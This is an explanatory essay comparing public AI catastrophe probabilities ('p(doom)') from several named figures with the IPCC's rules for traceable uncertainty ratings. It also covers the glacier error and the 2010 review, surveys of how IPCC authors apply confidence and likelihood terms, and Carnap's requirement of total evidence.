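# Documentation standards that make expert risk estimates traceable to their evidence

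## What a published probability leaves out

Documentation standards for risk estimates specify what an expert must write down next to a probability so that others can see where it came from. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has such rules for its authors. US intelligence agencies, environmental modellers, and the people who run expert panels and forecasting tournaments have their own. The rules differ a good deal in form, but each produces some kind of *evidence record*, a document that states what a probability judgment is based on.

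Researchers and executives give interviews and write posts in which they state their personal probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, informally called "p(doom)". Other people often repeat these numbers without whatever reasoning produced them.

### Four public figures

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted an accusation that the leading AI developers were gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, backed Coxon and added a probability. The article set Hubinger's figure beside older ones from Elon Musk, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The table shows how much each speaker specified, based on press reports of the original remarks.

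| Speaker | Number | Event | Period | Conditions | Evidence or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 10–20% | annihilation, or that AI "goes bad" | five to ten years, or none | none | none |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none | none |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI systems take over | none | none | a "wild guess" |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none | names a source of danger, no derivation |

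Musk's row has two entries because he gave the same range for two events. Reilly reported in *The Spectator* that Musk told Senator Ted Cruz that annihilation within five to ten years was 10 to 20% likely, and that he had told a conference in Riyadh the previous October that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI going bad. The first event is much narrower than the second, so the same range fits both only if nearly every bad outcome is annihilation within a decade. It seems unlikely that Musk meant that. IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care*, covering another appearance, noted that Musk did not elaborate on his reasoning.

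Amodei gave his 25% estimate in answer to a question on stage, and reports differ on what he was asked. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. In Axios' post about the exchange, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, the interviewer asks whether AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar takes the answer to include serious misuse and threats to societal systems. Amodei gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves no probability for a middling future. He seems to have been speaking loosely rather than carefully dividing up the possibilities.

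The event that Hinton's figure refers to changed in the reporting. In the interview quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, the figure was the chance that AI systems take over, but in the September 2026 Axios article it is the chance that AI causes human extinction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites two more numbers from Hinton: 10% for humanity being wiped out within 20 years, as a reasonable figure to give governments, and more than 50% for "the existential threat". Hinton has been candid about the method, telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is reporting a gut feeling (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

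Hubinger's estimate is the best specified of the four. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* adds that Hubinger thinks the danger lies in superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, rather than in current models. But Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to four.

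These gaps can be large enough to swallow a whole disagreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, finds that "doom" generally takes in extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization, and that no standard method exists for estimating its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks anyone who assigns a catastrophe probability to define the event, the setting in which people deploy the AI, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions. It also separates a civilization-scale catastrophe, C, from an existential outcome, E, such as extinction or the permanent loss of human agency. The two overlap only partly, since people might recover from a catastrophe, or might lose their agency gradually without one. By the ordinary rules of probability,

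P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

Suppose someone gives a 25% chance of a catastrophe, a 20% chance that a catastrophe would lead to an existential outcome, and a 1% chance of an existential outcome by the gradual route (all invented values). Then P(E), the probability of an existential outcome, is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.01, or 6%. That person could honestly answer a question about "doom" with either 25% or 6%.

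The conditions attached to an estimate matter just as much. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. A person who put 95% on that claim but only 10% on anyone building such a system within the decade would put the chance of extinction in that decade at 9.5%, ignoring other routes. Another person who thought superintelligence was nearly certain to arrive in that time, and about 10% likely to be fatal, would publish almost the same number. Yet the first person would presumably care most about whether anyone builds superintelligence, and the second about how it is built.

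### Credence and the evidence behind it

All of these numbers are *credences*. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, and Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* describes the standard way to give it a meaning, as a fair betting ratio. Someone with a credence of 0.1 regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. (Nobody could collect on extinction, so there the bet is only a thought experiment.)

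Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of p(doom), contrasts such estimates with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who studied parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but readers can't trace a credence to its evidence unless the person who holds it cites that evidence.

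In *On Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap writes probability in this sense as c(h, e), the degree to which evidence *e* confirms hypothesis *h*. The value depends on both, so a speaker who publishes it without the evidence leaves out half of what determines it. Reichenbach, working from a different theory of probability, argues similarly in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability* that a probability statement that omits its condition is elliptical, and that the omission is acceptable only where the context makes the condition obvious. Everybody can fill in the throw of a die when told "the chance of a six is 1/6", but it is hard to say what a listener should fill in for Amodei's 25%.

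Because evidence and number can come apart, two people may give the same number on quite different grounds. One person has never seen a certain coin and gives heads 50%. Another has tossed it a thousand times, counted 500 heads, and also says 50%. (How much evidence a credence rests on, its *weight*, is a separate matter from which way the evidence points.)

Two people can also agree about the evidence and still reach different probabilities. Suppose both read the same report and agree that its findings are four times as likely if a certain danger is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, each should multiply their prior odds by four. The one who started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, ends at 4 to 99, just under 4%. The one who started at 20%, or 1 to 4, ends at even odds, or 50%. Their different priors leave their estimates more than 45 percentage points apart.

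If two experts assign different probabilities on the same evidence, at least one of them has erred on Carnap's original view, because he treated c(h, e), the degree to which evidence e confirms hypothesis h, as a matter of logic. The Bayesian theory that largely replaced his treats probability as personal degree of belief, so both experts may be rational (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Published probabilities alone do not show whether AI experts disagree because they have different evidence or because they have different starting points, which is partly an empirical question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites work by Field that traces some of the spread to how familiar experts are with the main ideas of AI safety, which would be a difference in evidence. But in the tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues,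 2025), four months of argument barely moved specialists or generalists, which is more what one would expect from different starting points.

### The requirement of total evidence

If a probability always depends on some body of evidence, a person using one has to choose which evidence to include. Carnap held that anyone who wants to act on a probability should base it on all the relevant evidence available at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* traces this *requirement of total evidence* to his 1950 book on probability. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, likewise identifies the overall support for a hypothesis with its probability given the total evidence.

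A traveller knows that a flight left an hour late. Given that fact alone, a late arrival is very likely. The traveller has also just heard the pilot announce a strong tailwind and an on-time arrival. The high probability of a late arrival is still correct given the late departure alone, but it would be foolish to bet on it, and the requirement exists to rule out such bets.

A probability alone doesn't show which considerations its author weighed. One expert might arrive at 10% after considering both the failures of current alignment methods and the chance that governments will slow development, while another might arrive at 10% after considering only the failures. Leaving out government action might have doubled the second expert's estimate or hardly changed it.

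Patrick Suppes doubted that anyone could comply in the way Carnap envisaged. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* he points out that working statisticians often use less than all their data because the full set is too unwieldy, and takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the ideal of an explicit list. He also observes that deductive logic has no such requirement. (It needs none: a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises one adds, whereas one more fact can overturn a probability.)

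Suppes seems right about the list, since nobody can write down everything they know that bears on the future of AI. But an incomplete record can still be useful, because a reader who sees what an author considered can notice what is missing and ask whether it would have changed the answer. The reader can find a breach of the requirement this way, though a record can never prove compliance.

### Why outcomes cannot do the checking

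Forecasters on ordinary subjects can earn trust without explaining their reasoning if they are right often enough. Scoring rules measure their accuracy. Under the Brier score, a forecast of probability *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, and a lower average is better. Over many questions, one can also check *calibration*, which is whether events a forecaster calls 17% likely happen about 17% of the time.

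Human extinction is a single question, and if it happened nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives the next ten years, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who said 20% gets 0.04, where lower is better. But both expected survival, at 99% and 80%, so survival favours the first forecast by a factor of only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, which is too little to refute the second. The Cosmos Institute essay makes the same criticism of a p(doom) of 30%, which no outcome would show to be wrong.

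Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions does not make an estimate of AI extinction risk credible either. Extinction by AI resembles nothing in the record, so skill at predicting elections may not carry over, and it is too far off to give feedback in time. Ordinary scoring also barely penalizes people who exaggerate small risks, which they show with two imaginary forecasters. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two answer different questions, each must make on the order of a trillion forecasts before F has a 95% chance of the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, a harsher rule, each needs about a hundred million. So many are needed because G errs on only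 one question in a hundred, by at most a percentage point, and luck on the other questions hides the difference.

The figure of a trillion questions depends heavily on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel, and a similar calculation would give tens of thousands. That is still more than a person could answer carefully.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) made the one serious attempt at a substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. Their method, described in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divides forecasters with strong track records into separate teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. In a randomized experiment on questions that did resolve, forecasters under this rule were as accurate as those scored against outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no accuracy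 incentive.

Forecasters rewarded for matching each other can do so by guessing lazily. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Agreement on zero is as stable as agreement on 500 million after serious modelling. To exclude the lazy solution, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that effort brings anyone closer to the truth about AI catastrophe, since so little evidence exists. They add that forecasters can now easily converge on published medians.

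Reciprocal scoring also fits poorly with Carnap's requirement. A forecaster who has read a relevant article that the other team is unlikely to have seen scores better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recognise this and propose large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. Large teams help with obscure articles, but perhaps less with knowledge held only by the staff of one laboratory. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend treating such scores warily, as imperfect proxies. They also note that people want explanations of what a stand-alone probability means, and count this among the problems still to solve.

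### Traceable, checkable, comparable

Readers can still examine how someone arrived at the number, and an evidence record can help them do so to different degrees. An estimate is *traceable* if a reader can follow it back to its evidence and assumptions. It is *checkable* if an outsider could use the record to show that the estimate is poorly supported or wrongly derived. Two estimates are *comparable* if they concern the same event, period and conditions, so that a reader can find the source of any difference.

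Suppose a plumber tells a homeowner that the boiler has a 30% chance of breaking down this winter, because it is fifteen years old and it knocks. The homeowner can trace the estimate to its evidence but can't check it, because the plumber hasn't explained why age and knocking imply 30% rather than 10%. Now suppose the plumber adds that 12 of the 40 boilers of that model and age in the firm's records broke down last winter, and that the knocking did not affect the estimate. The homeowner can ask to see the records. If four of the 12 recorded breakdowns were actually routine services, the estimate should have been 8 in 40, or 20%.

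A second plumber, with equally good records, estimates 10%. That estimate can also be checked, but it is the probability that the boiler will need *replacement before Christmas*, so the homeowner can't compare the two estimates until one plumber answers the other's question.

By these tests, Hubinger's figure is partly comparable, because it names an event and a period, but it is barely traceable. The other three fail almost completely. Shendruk, who calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", thinks an agreed method would not help, because there is nothing to put into it. That may be true of many estimates, but readers can only check if there is a record. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, used the written reasons of tournament participants to argue that forecasters of AI extinction were mostly speculating.

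## The IPCC's rules for traceable accounts

The IPCC assesses published climate research and does none of its own. Every few years, volunteer scientists review the literature in long chapters, and three working groups condense the chapters into short summaries, which government delegates approve line by line. Working Group I covers the physical climate, Working Group II the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III ways of limiting emissions. Policymakers mostly read the summaries, where one sentence may represent dozens of studies and a long argument among authors. In 2000, the IPCC issued its first common rules for tracing such a sentence back to its basis. It replaced them in 2005 and again in 2010.

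### The guidance of 2000 and 2005

Early IPCC reports used "probable", "likely" or "doubtful" without an agreed meaning. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance on uncertainty, published in the same volume as the IPCC's *Costing Methodologies* (2000). They wanted report authors to give probabilities where they could, because people who model climate policy need them and would otherwise have to invent their own, with less expertise. They used "probability" to mean the degree of belief among lead authors and reviewers, given the current observations, models and theory. Such a probability is a credence, like p(doom), but a collective one.

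For each major finding, authors were to identify the factors that most affected the conclusion, record the ranges in the literature and decide how precise an answer the science allowed. They were then to describe the possible values, starting with the extremes, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. After rating the state of knowledge, they were to write a "traceable account" of how they had constructed the estimate, including the main evidence, the standards they had applied and how they had combined different lines of evidence. A formal survey of expert judgment was optional.

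One purpose of the account was to let other people redo the work. If authors averaged regional figures into a global one, another researcher should be able to find the regional figures and combine them differently. Moss and Schneider also didn't want authors to hide a disagreement among experts by averaging their estimates. They cited a survey of 16 climate scientists in which one gave a radically different estimate from the other 15, and advised showing such "schools of thought" separately.

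The confidence scale of 2000 consisted of probability bands, with "high confidence" running from 67 to 95% and "medium confidence" from 33 to 67%. Moss and Schneider saw how authors might abuse it. Someone who knows almost nothing about El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, could honestly claim medium confidence that global warming "could increase" its frequency, since an increase and a decrease would look equally likely. They preferred a claim with some content, such as that more than two degrees of warming would make El Niño substantially more frequent. (They had low confidence in that one.)

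In the Third Assessment Report of 2001, Working Group II adopted the confidence scale, Working Group I devised a separate scale for the likelihood of outcomes, and Working Group III used neither. For the Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2005) offered every working group three scales. The first described the amount of evidence and the degree of expert agreement in words. The second expressed confidence that a statement was correct as a rough chance, so "high confidence" meant about 8 out of 10. The third gave the likelihood of a well-defined outcome, with "very likely" meaning more than 90%. Authors still had to write traceable accounts, and the IPCC told them not to trivialize statements just to raise the confidence they could assign.

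With three scales to choose from, each group picked a favourite for the 2007 reports.

| Working group | Main scale | A finding from its 2007 summary, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| I | likelihood | Heat waves and heavy precipitation will very likely continue to become more frequent |
| II | confidence | Adapting coasts will be harder in developing countries than in developed ones (high confidence) |
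| III | evidence and agreement | Under current policies, global emissions will keep growing over the next few decades (high agreement, much evidence) |

Working Group III avoided numbers because its subject depends on human choices, which it considered unsuited to numerical scales. That is a respectable reason, but readers could not tell whether the third finding in the table was firmer than the second, because there was no way to convert "much evidence" into a probability.

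### The glacier error

In early 2010, errors came to light in the Fourth Assessment Report. The most notorious concerned the Himalayan glaciers. Working Group II had written that, at the current rate of warming, the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 or sooner was "very high". It contradicted this in the next sentence, projecting that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The authors cited a report by the conservation group WWF that had not been peer reviewed.

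The errors came to light shortly after someone leaked e-mails between prominent climate scientists, which critics read as evidence of manipulated data. In March 2010, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of the world's science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. When the council announced its results that August, it acknowledged that the errors were part of the reason for the review.

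The IPCC archives every reviewer's comment along with the authors' reply, so the committee could reconstruct what had gone wrong. *Climate change assessments* (InterAcademy Council, 2010) reports that none of the six experts who reviewed the first draft of the glacier section criticized it. In the second round, David Saltz of Ben Gurion University spotted the contradiction and wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors replied, "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University cited research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the references and would consider them for the final version. An IPCC staff member complained that the whole section had only one reference.

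Two reviewers had therefore raised the right doubts before publication, but the editors responsible for making authors respond to comments did not insist that they do so. The archive did not prevent the error, but it let outsiders find the exact comments that the authors had failed to act on, which no one could do for a number from an interview.

### What the review found, and what it recommended

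The glacier claim was a factual error. The InterAcademy Council found a broader problem in how Working Group II rated its findings. For example, the group assigned "high confidence", or about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, to the finding that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. The evidence was a small number of unpublished studies. The committee argued that rating the evidence instead would have shown readers how weak it was.

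The wording "up to 50%" made things worse because it also covers a fall of 2%, and the committee noted that one could therefore call the statement certain to be true. Most readers would take the claim in a stronger sense, which was badly supported.

Other findings were vague. Working Group II had high confidence that central and eastern Europe would see drier summers, more heat-related health risks, less productive forests and more peatland fires, but it didn't say when or at what level of warming. It had very high confidence that "some future impacts" of climate change would harm nearly all European regions. Many of the 71 conclusions in that part of the summary were similarly imprecise. The committee thought it wrong to attach probabilities to such statements, because authors could then earn high ratings by saying very little. The same standard would rule out giving a 25% probability to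 things going "really, really badly".

It was also unclear to the committee whose judgments the ratings expressed, or how the authors had reached them, even though the guidance had called for traceable accounts since 2000. The committee made six recommendations on uncertainty:

- Every working group should rate evidence and agreement in its summary, and may add probabilities where appropriate.
- Lead authors should give a traceable account of how they arrived at their ratings and likelihoods.
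- Authors should assign probabilities only to well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and should indicate whether the number comes from measurements, models or expert judgment.
- Authors should not use the confidence scale to put probabilities on ill-defined outcomes.
- Likelihood terms should appear together with their numbers, because people interpret the words differently even when they have the definitions in front of them.
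- Where practical, authors should obtain probabilities for key results by formal expert elicitation, since informal consensus tends to give too little weight to extreme outcomes.

Elsewhere the committee urged lead authors to document that they had considered a range of scientific views. It suggested that chapters could cite every paper the authors had considered and explain how they reached their conclusions. (It also doubted that a separate confidence rating adds anything to a likelihood.)

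### The 2010 guidance note

IPCC scientists met in California in July 2010, before the review appeared, to work on new rules, which they finished in November. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) puts the traceable account at the start of the process. This account is a passage in the chapter where authors evaluate the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a key finding, and the degree of agreement. It may also cover the standards of evidence they applied, their assumptions, and how they reconciled conflicting lines of evidence.

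In 2000, the account had to give the authors' reasons for adopting a particular probability distribution. Under the 2010 definition, authors could describe their evidence thoroughly without explaining why it supports "very likely" rather than "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for the method behind a full probability distribution, but for a single likelihood they ask only for the assumptions and an estimate of the role of *structural uncertainty*, the chance that the models or concepts are wrong or incomplete.

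Authors next rate the evidence for the finding and the agreement on it. Evidence is rated limited, medium or robust, and is generally most robust when several independent lines of good evidence are consistent. Agreement is rated low, medium or high, and refers to agreement across the scientific community rather than just the chapter team. The two ratings place the finding on a three-by-three grid, and its position there determines what else the authors may publish.

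| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | confidence or probability, if possible | confidence or probability, if possible | confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | no explicit rule | no explicit rule | confidence or probability, if possible |
| **Low agreement** | the two ratings only | no explicit rule | confidence or probability, if possible |

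*Confidence* combines the two ratings into one of five levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. It increases towards the top right of the grid, but no formula determines the level, so two teams could assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. Authors should publish low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and should explain why they include them.

The IPCC removed the numbers from its confidence scale for the Fifth Assessment Report (AR5). In the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the heads of the working groups present this as their answer to the complaint about assigning probabilities to ill-defined outcomes, since readers can no longer interpret "high confidence" as an 80% probability. But this seems to solve only part of the problem, because a team could still attach "very high confidence" to a vague statement, such as that climate change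 will pose challenges to many sectors.

*Likelihood* kept its numbers.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so "likely" means "at least about 66%" and includes a probability of 97%. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore prefer that authors give a range or distribution when they have one. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. Authors may use the phrase for heads after tossing a coin a thousand times, but if they have never seen the coin, they have to say that the evidence is limited.

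Authors use six criteria, labelled A to F, to match the form of a statement to what they know. The examples in this table are invented and concern a river's summer flow in 2050.

| | What authors can establish | What they report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not even the direction of change | evidence and agreement ratings, no confidence level | Flow could rise or fall (limited evidence, low agreement) |
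| B | the direction but not the size | confidence, if possible | Flow will fall (medium confidence) |
| C | an order of magnitude | confidence, if possible | Flow will fall by tens of per cent (medium confidence) |
| D | a range | likelihood if possible, otherwise confidence | Flow will likely fall by 10 to 30% |
| E | the probability of an event or outcome | likelihood | Flow is very unlikely to meet the city's needs |
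| F | a full probability distribution | a graph or percentiles | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles: falls of 8, 19 and 34% |

Each criterion requires its own explanations. Under A, for instance, authors describe the conditions that would change the river in either direction, and under D they explain what sets the outer bounds of the range. Under E and F, confidence should be high or very high, and authors may then leave it unstated, but if it is lower they should say so. A "very likely" without a stated confidence level in an IPCC summary therefore also implies a judgment about the quality of the evidence.

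When one finding depends on another, the IPCC rates cause and effect separately. A team might be very sure that an ice sheet's collapse would flood a certain coast, but quite unsure whether the ice sheet will collapse. If AI researchers did the same, readers could tell whether someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% mainly doubts that superintelligence will arrive or that it would be fatal.

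Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that authors working as a group tend to converge on a view someone has already expressed and become overconfident in it, and that they stay too close to figures from earlier reports. As one remedy, they suggest that each author write down an individual assessment of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. They don't ask authors to publish these assessments, so readers see only the group's rating unless the chapter also reports how much the individual assessments differed.

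### From a summary sentence to the studies

Working Group I's 2021 report, part of the Sixth Assessment, applies the rules to *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Moss and Schneider had used this quantity in the IPCC guidance of 2000 to illustrate the need for better explanations, since its published range of 1.5 to 4.5°C had not changed since 1979. The 2021 summary gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with high confidence. The very likely range runs from 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence).

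A bracketed reference at the end of the paragraph points to sections 7.4 and 7.5 of the full report, which assess four lines of evidence: physical understanding of the climate, the warming recorded since the 19th century, climates of the distant past, and patterns across climate models that link sensitivity to something scientists can observe.

The physical line of evidence is a calculation that anyone can repeat. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.93 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface. A warmer planet radiates more heat to space, but other changes offset part of that loss. In watts per square metre for each degree of warming, the authors give −3.22 for the extra radiation, +1.30 for water vapour and the related change in how temperature varies with height, +0.35 for surfaces that reflect less sunlight as ice melts, +0.42 for clouds and −0.01 for everything else. These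 add up to −1.16, so the planet must warm by 3.93/1.16, or about 3.4°C, to offset the added heating.

Clouds are the most uncertain item. The authors add up the +0.42 from separate estimates for different kinds of cloud and cite the studies behind each. For low clouds over subtropical oceans, they cite satellite studies, fine-scale simulations and a 2017 review by Stephen Klein and colleagues, and they have high confidence that these clouds amplify warming. A sceptic who thinks that clouds make no net difference can replace +0.42 with zero and get about 2.5°C, but then has to explain what is wrong with the studies.

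The account is harder to follow where the authors combine the four lines of evidence. The physical line alone gives a very likely range of 2.1 to 7.7°C, but the final upper bound is 5°C. The authors lowered it because other evidence counts against high values, including evidence from past climates that makes anything above 4.5°C unlikely. They gave the bound only medium confidence because they could not rule out higher values. They justify it in prose, without a formula, so a reader can follow their reasons but can't recompute the number. Steven Sherwood and colleagues, whose 2020 assessment the chapter draws on, combined several lines of evidence by formula and got a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. The IPCC's range is only 0.3°C wider at each end, which suggests that the final judgment made little difference in this case.

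## What IPCC authors did with the rules

The authors who assessed climate sensitivity had decades of research to draw on and were used to working with probabilities. Hundreds of other authors apply the same rules to crop yields, migration or carbon taxes. A reader who sees "high confidence" in two chapters will probably assume it means the same thing in both. Researchers have tested that assumption by counting the terms in published reports and asking authors how they choose them.

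### The drift towards confidence levels

In 2017, Katharine Mach and colleagues published an analysis of the uncertainty terms in the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports. Over time, IPCC authors used more of these terms and increasingly preferred confidence levels, while statements of low certainty became rarer in the summaries for policymakers. Working Group I still used likelihood terms more than the other groups. Author teams also combined confidence with likelihood in different ways, often without explaining how, so the same pair of terms in two chapters may reflect different procedures.

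These trends continued in three special reports that the IPCC issued in 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and frozen regions. Summaries averaged 4.3 uncertainty terms per page in the Fourth Assessment Report and about 11 in the two 2019 reports. Confidence levels made up between 79 and 99% of the terms in each special report's summary. Ratings of evidence and agreement made up less than 2%, although authors still used those ratings often in the chapters.

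The InterAcademy Council had wanted every summary to include the ratings for evidence and agreement. Without them, a policymaker who reads "medium confidence" can't tell whether there are few studies but experts agree, or many studies with conflicting results. The first problem requires more research, and the second requires finding out why the results differ.

The choice of scale also depends on who writes the chapter. In the report on 1.5°C, a single chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms and had 42% of the report's authors with Working Group I experience. The chapter's subject matter probably explains part of this, but its differences from neighbouring chapters also partly reflect the habits of two disciplines.

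Some terms that look like ratings are not ratings. The land report states that large shifts in land use and crop choice will "likely" be necessary to keep up with demand, apparently in the everyday sense of the word. Readers can tell that no probability range lies behind it only because the word is not in italics. One author recalled that several times while drafting he or she wanted to write "unlikely" but had to settle for phrases such as "evidence is unconvincing that".

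### Low ratings stay in the chapters

Low-certainty statements are fairly common in the chapters of the special reports but almost absent from the summaries. Authors explained in interviews that space is short and that governments may ask why they should read about something the scientists doubt. An author who wants a low-confidence finding in the summary has to fight for it.

That roughly follows the 2010 guidance, but it also means that a summary full of high ratings may reflect careful selection more than a well-understood subject.

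In *The Evolution of Communicating the Uncertainty of Climate Change to Policymakers*, Molina and Abadal (2021) sorted 837 statements from the summaries of four assessments into five levels of certainty.

| Year of report | Statements | Share rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 383 | 32.8% |
| 2001 | 172 | 43.0% |
| 2007 | 87 | 68.9% |
| 2014 | 195 | 70.2% |

Molina and Abadal attribute the rise mainly to better science, and suggest it may have helped governments reach agreements such as the Paris accord of 2015. Climate science did improve in those years, but the selection of findings for the summaries could produce a similar pattern. Molina and Abadal themselves cite a count in which most findings in Working Group I's full report, from the same cycle as the 2014 summary, had an intermediate level of confidence.

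Their coding is also a problem. To compare reports with different vocabularies, they put "very likely", "very high confidence" and "robust evidence" in the same top category, although these terms measure different things. For the 2014 report, they count "very unlikely" as very low certainty, but a scientist who calls the collapse of an ocean current very unlikely is at least 90% sure that it won't happen. For the 2007 report, however, they put "very unlikely" in the top category when authors used it in a positive sense. The 1995 report predates the common guidance, so they had to judge how certain phrases such as "is expected to" sound.

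The direction of the trend is probably right, since it agrees with what Mach and colleagues found, but the percentages are rough. They reflect the text policymakers read, and we can't tell from them whether a "high confidence" finding in 2014 was as firm as one in 2001, or whether two chapters of the same report applied the same standard.

### From two ratings to one level

Most of the authors interviewed about the two 2019 reports treated the confidence level as the output of a formula, although the 2010 guidance has none. They read the three-by-three grid as a conversion table, in which "limited evidence, high agreement" becomes "medium confidence". Two interviewees thought that a confidence level also expresses the author's own backing for the finding. They saw the evidence and agreement ratings as only describing the literature, so an author can report them without vouching for the finding.

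Even authors who used the grid as a conversion table differed in when they converted. Some converted every clear case and kept the separate ratings for awkward combinations, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement". In chapter 4 of the land report, authors mostly kept the separate ratings in the main text and converted them only for the summaries. An unconverted pair of ratings therefore marks a difficult case in one chapter and is normal practice in another. One proposed remedy is for each team to fix its conversion rule at the start and print it in the chapter. Teams could still use different rules, but readers could allow for the differences.

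In 2018, early in the sixth assessment cycle, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors on how well they knew the guidance on confidence and how often they followed it (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022).

| Discipline | Familiar or very familiar | Follow it always or very frequently |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 87% | 81% |
| Earth sciences | 73% | 69% |
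| Life sciences | 66% | 52% |
| Social sciences | 64% | 53% |
| Engineering | 64% | 50% |

Only 16 physical scientists answered these questions, so the 81% represents 13 people. Many respondents may also have been new to the IPCC and learned the rules later. Still, if roughly half of the social scientists and engineers don't regularly follow the guidance, a rating in a policy chapter may not come from the same procedure as one in a physics chapter. One respondent doubted that the scales suit such subjects, asking, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

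The survey also asked respondents to assign confidence levels to combinations of evidence and agreement. They assigned higher levels for stronger evidence and greater agreement, giving slightly more weight to evidence. When evidence and agreement were both low, 88% assigned a confidence level, even though the guidance rules this out and the survey let them decline.

In the last exercise, respondents translated terms into probability ranges. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the whole range fell inside the official one.

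| Term shown to authors | Correct ranges |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This is a strict test, because the official range for "likely" starts at 66% and someone who takes it to mean 60 to 90% fails. The effect of the confidence level is harder to excuse. "Likely" officially covers the same range at every confidence level, but respondents moved their bounds towards 50% when the survey's wording included "medium confidence". Many seem to have treated medium confidence as a reason to lower the probability. If the people who write the reports do this, policymakers can hardly be expected to compare "likely (medium confidence)" in one chapter with a plain "likely" in another.

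People who reuse IPCC ratings as data tend to assume the ratings are more uniform than this. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), a machine-learning paper, describes a dataset of IPCC statements labeled with the confidence levels that IPCC authors assigned, and calls the labels coherent and about as objective as such measurements can be. It also notes that "very low confidence" is largely missing from final reports. A language model's ratings might differ from some of those labels because the model assessed the evidence badly, or because the chapter team used the scale in its own way.

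### Deadlines and weak oversight

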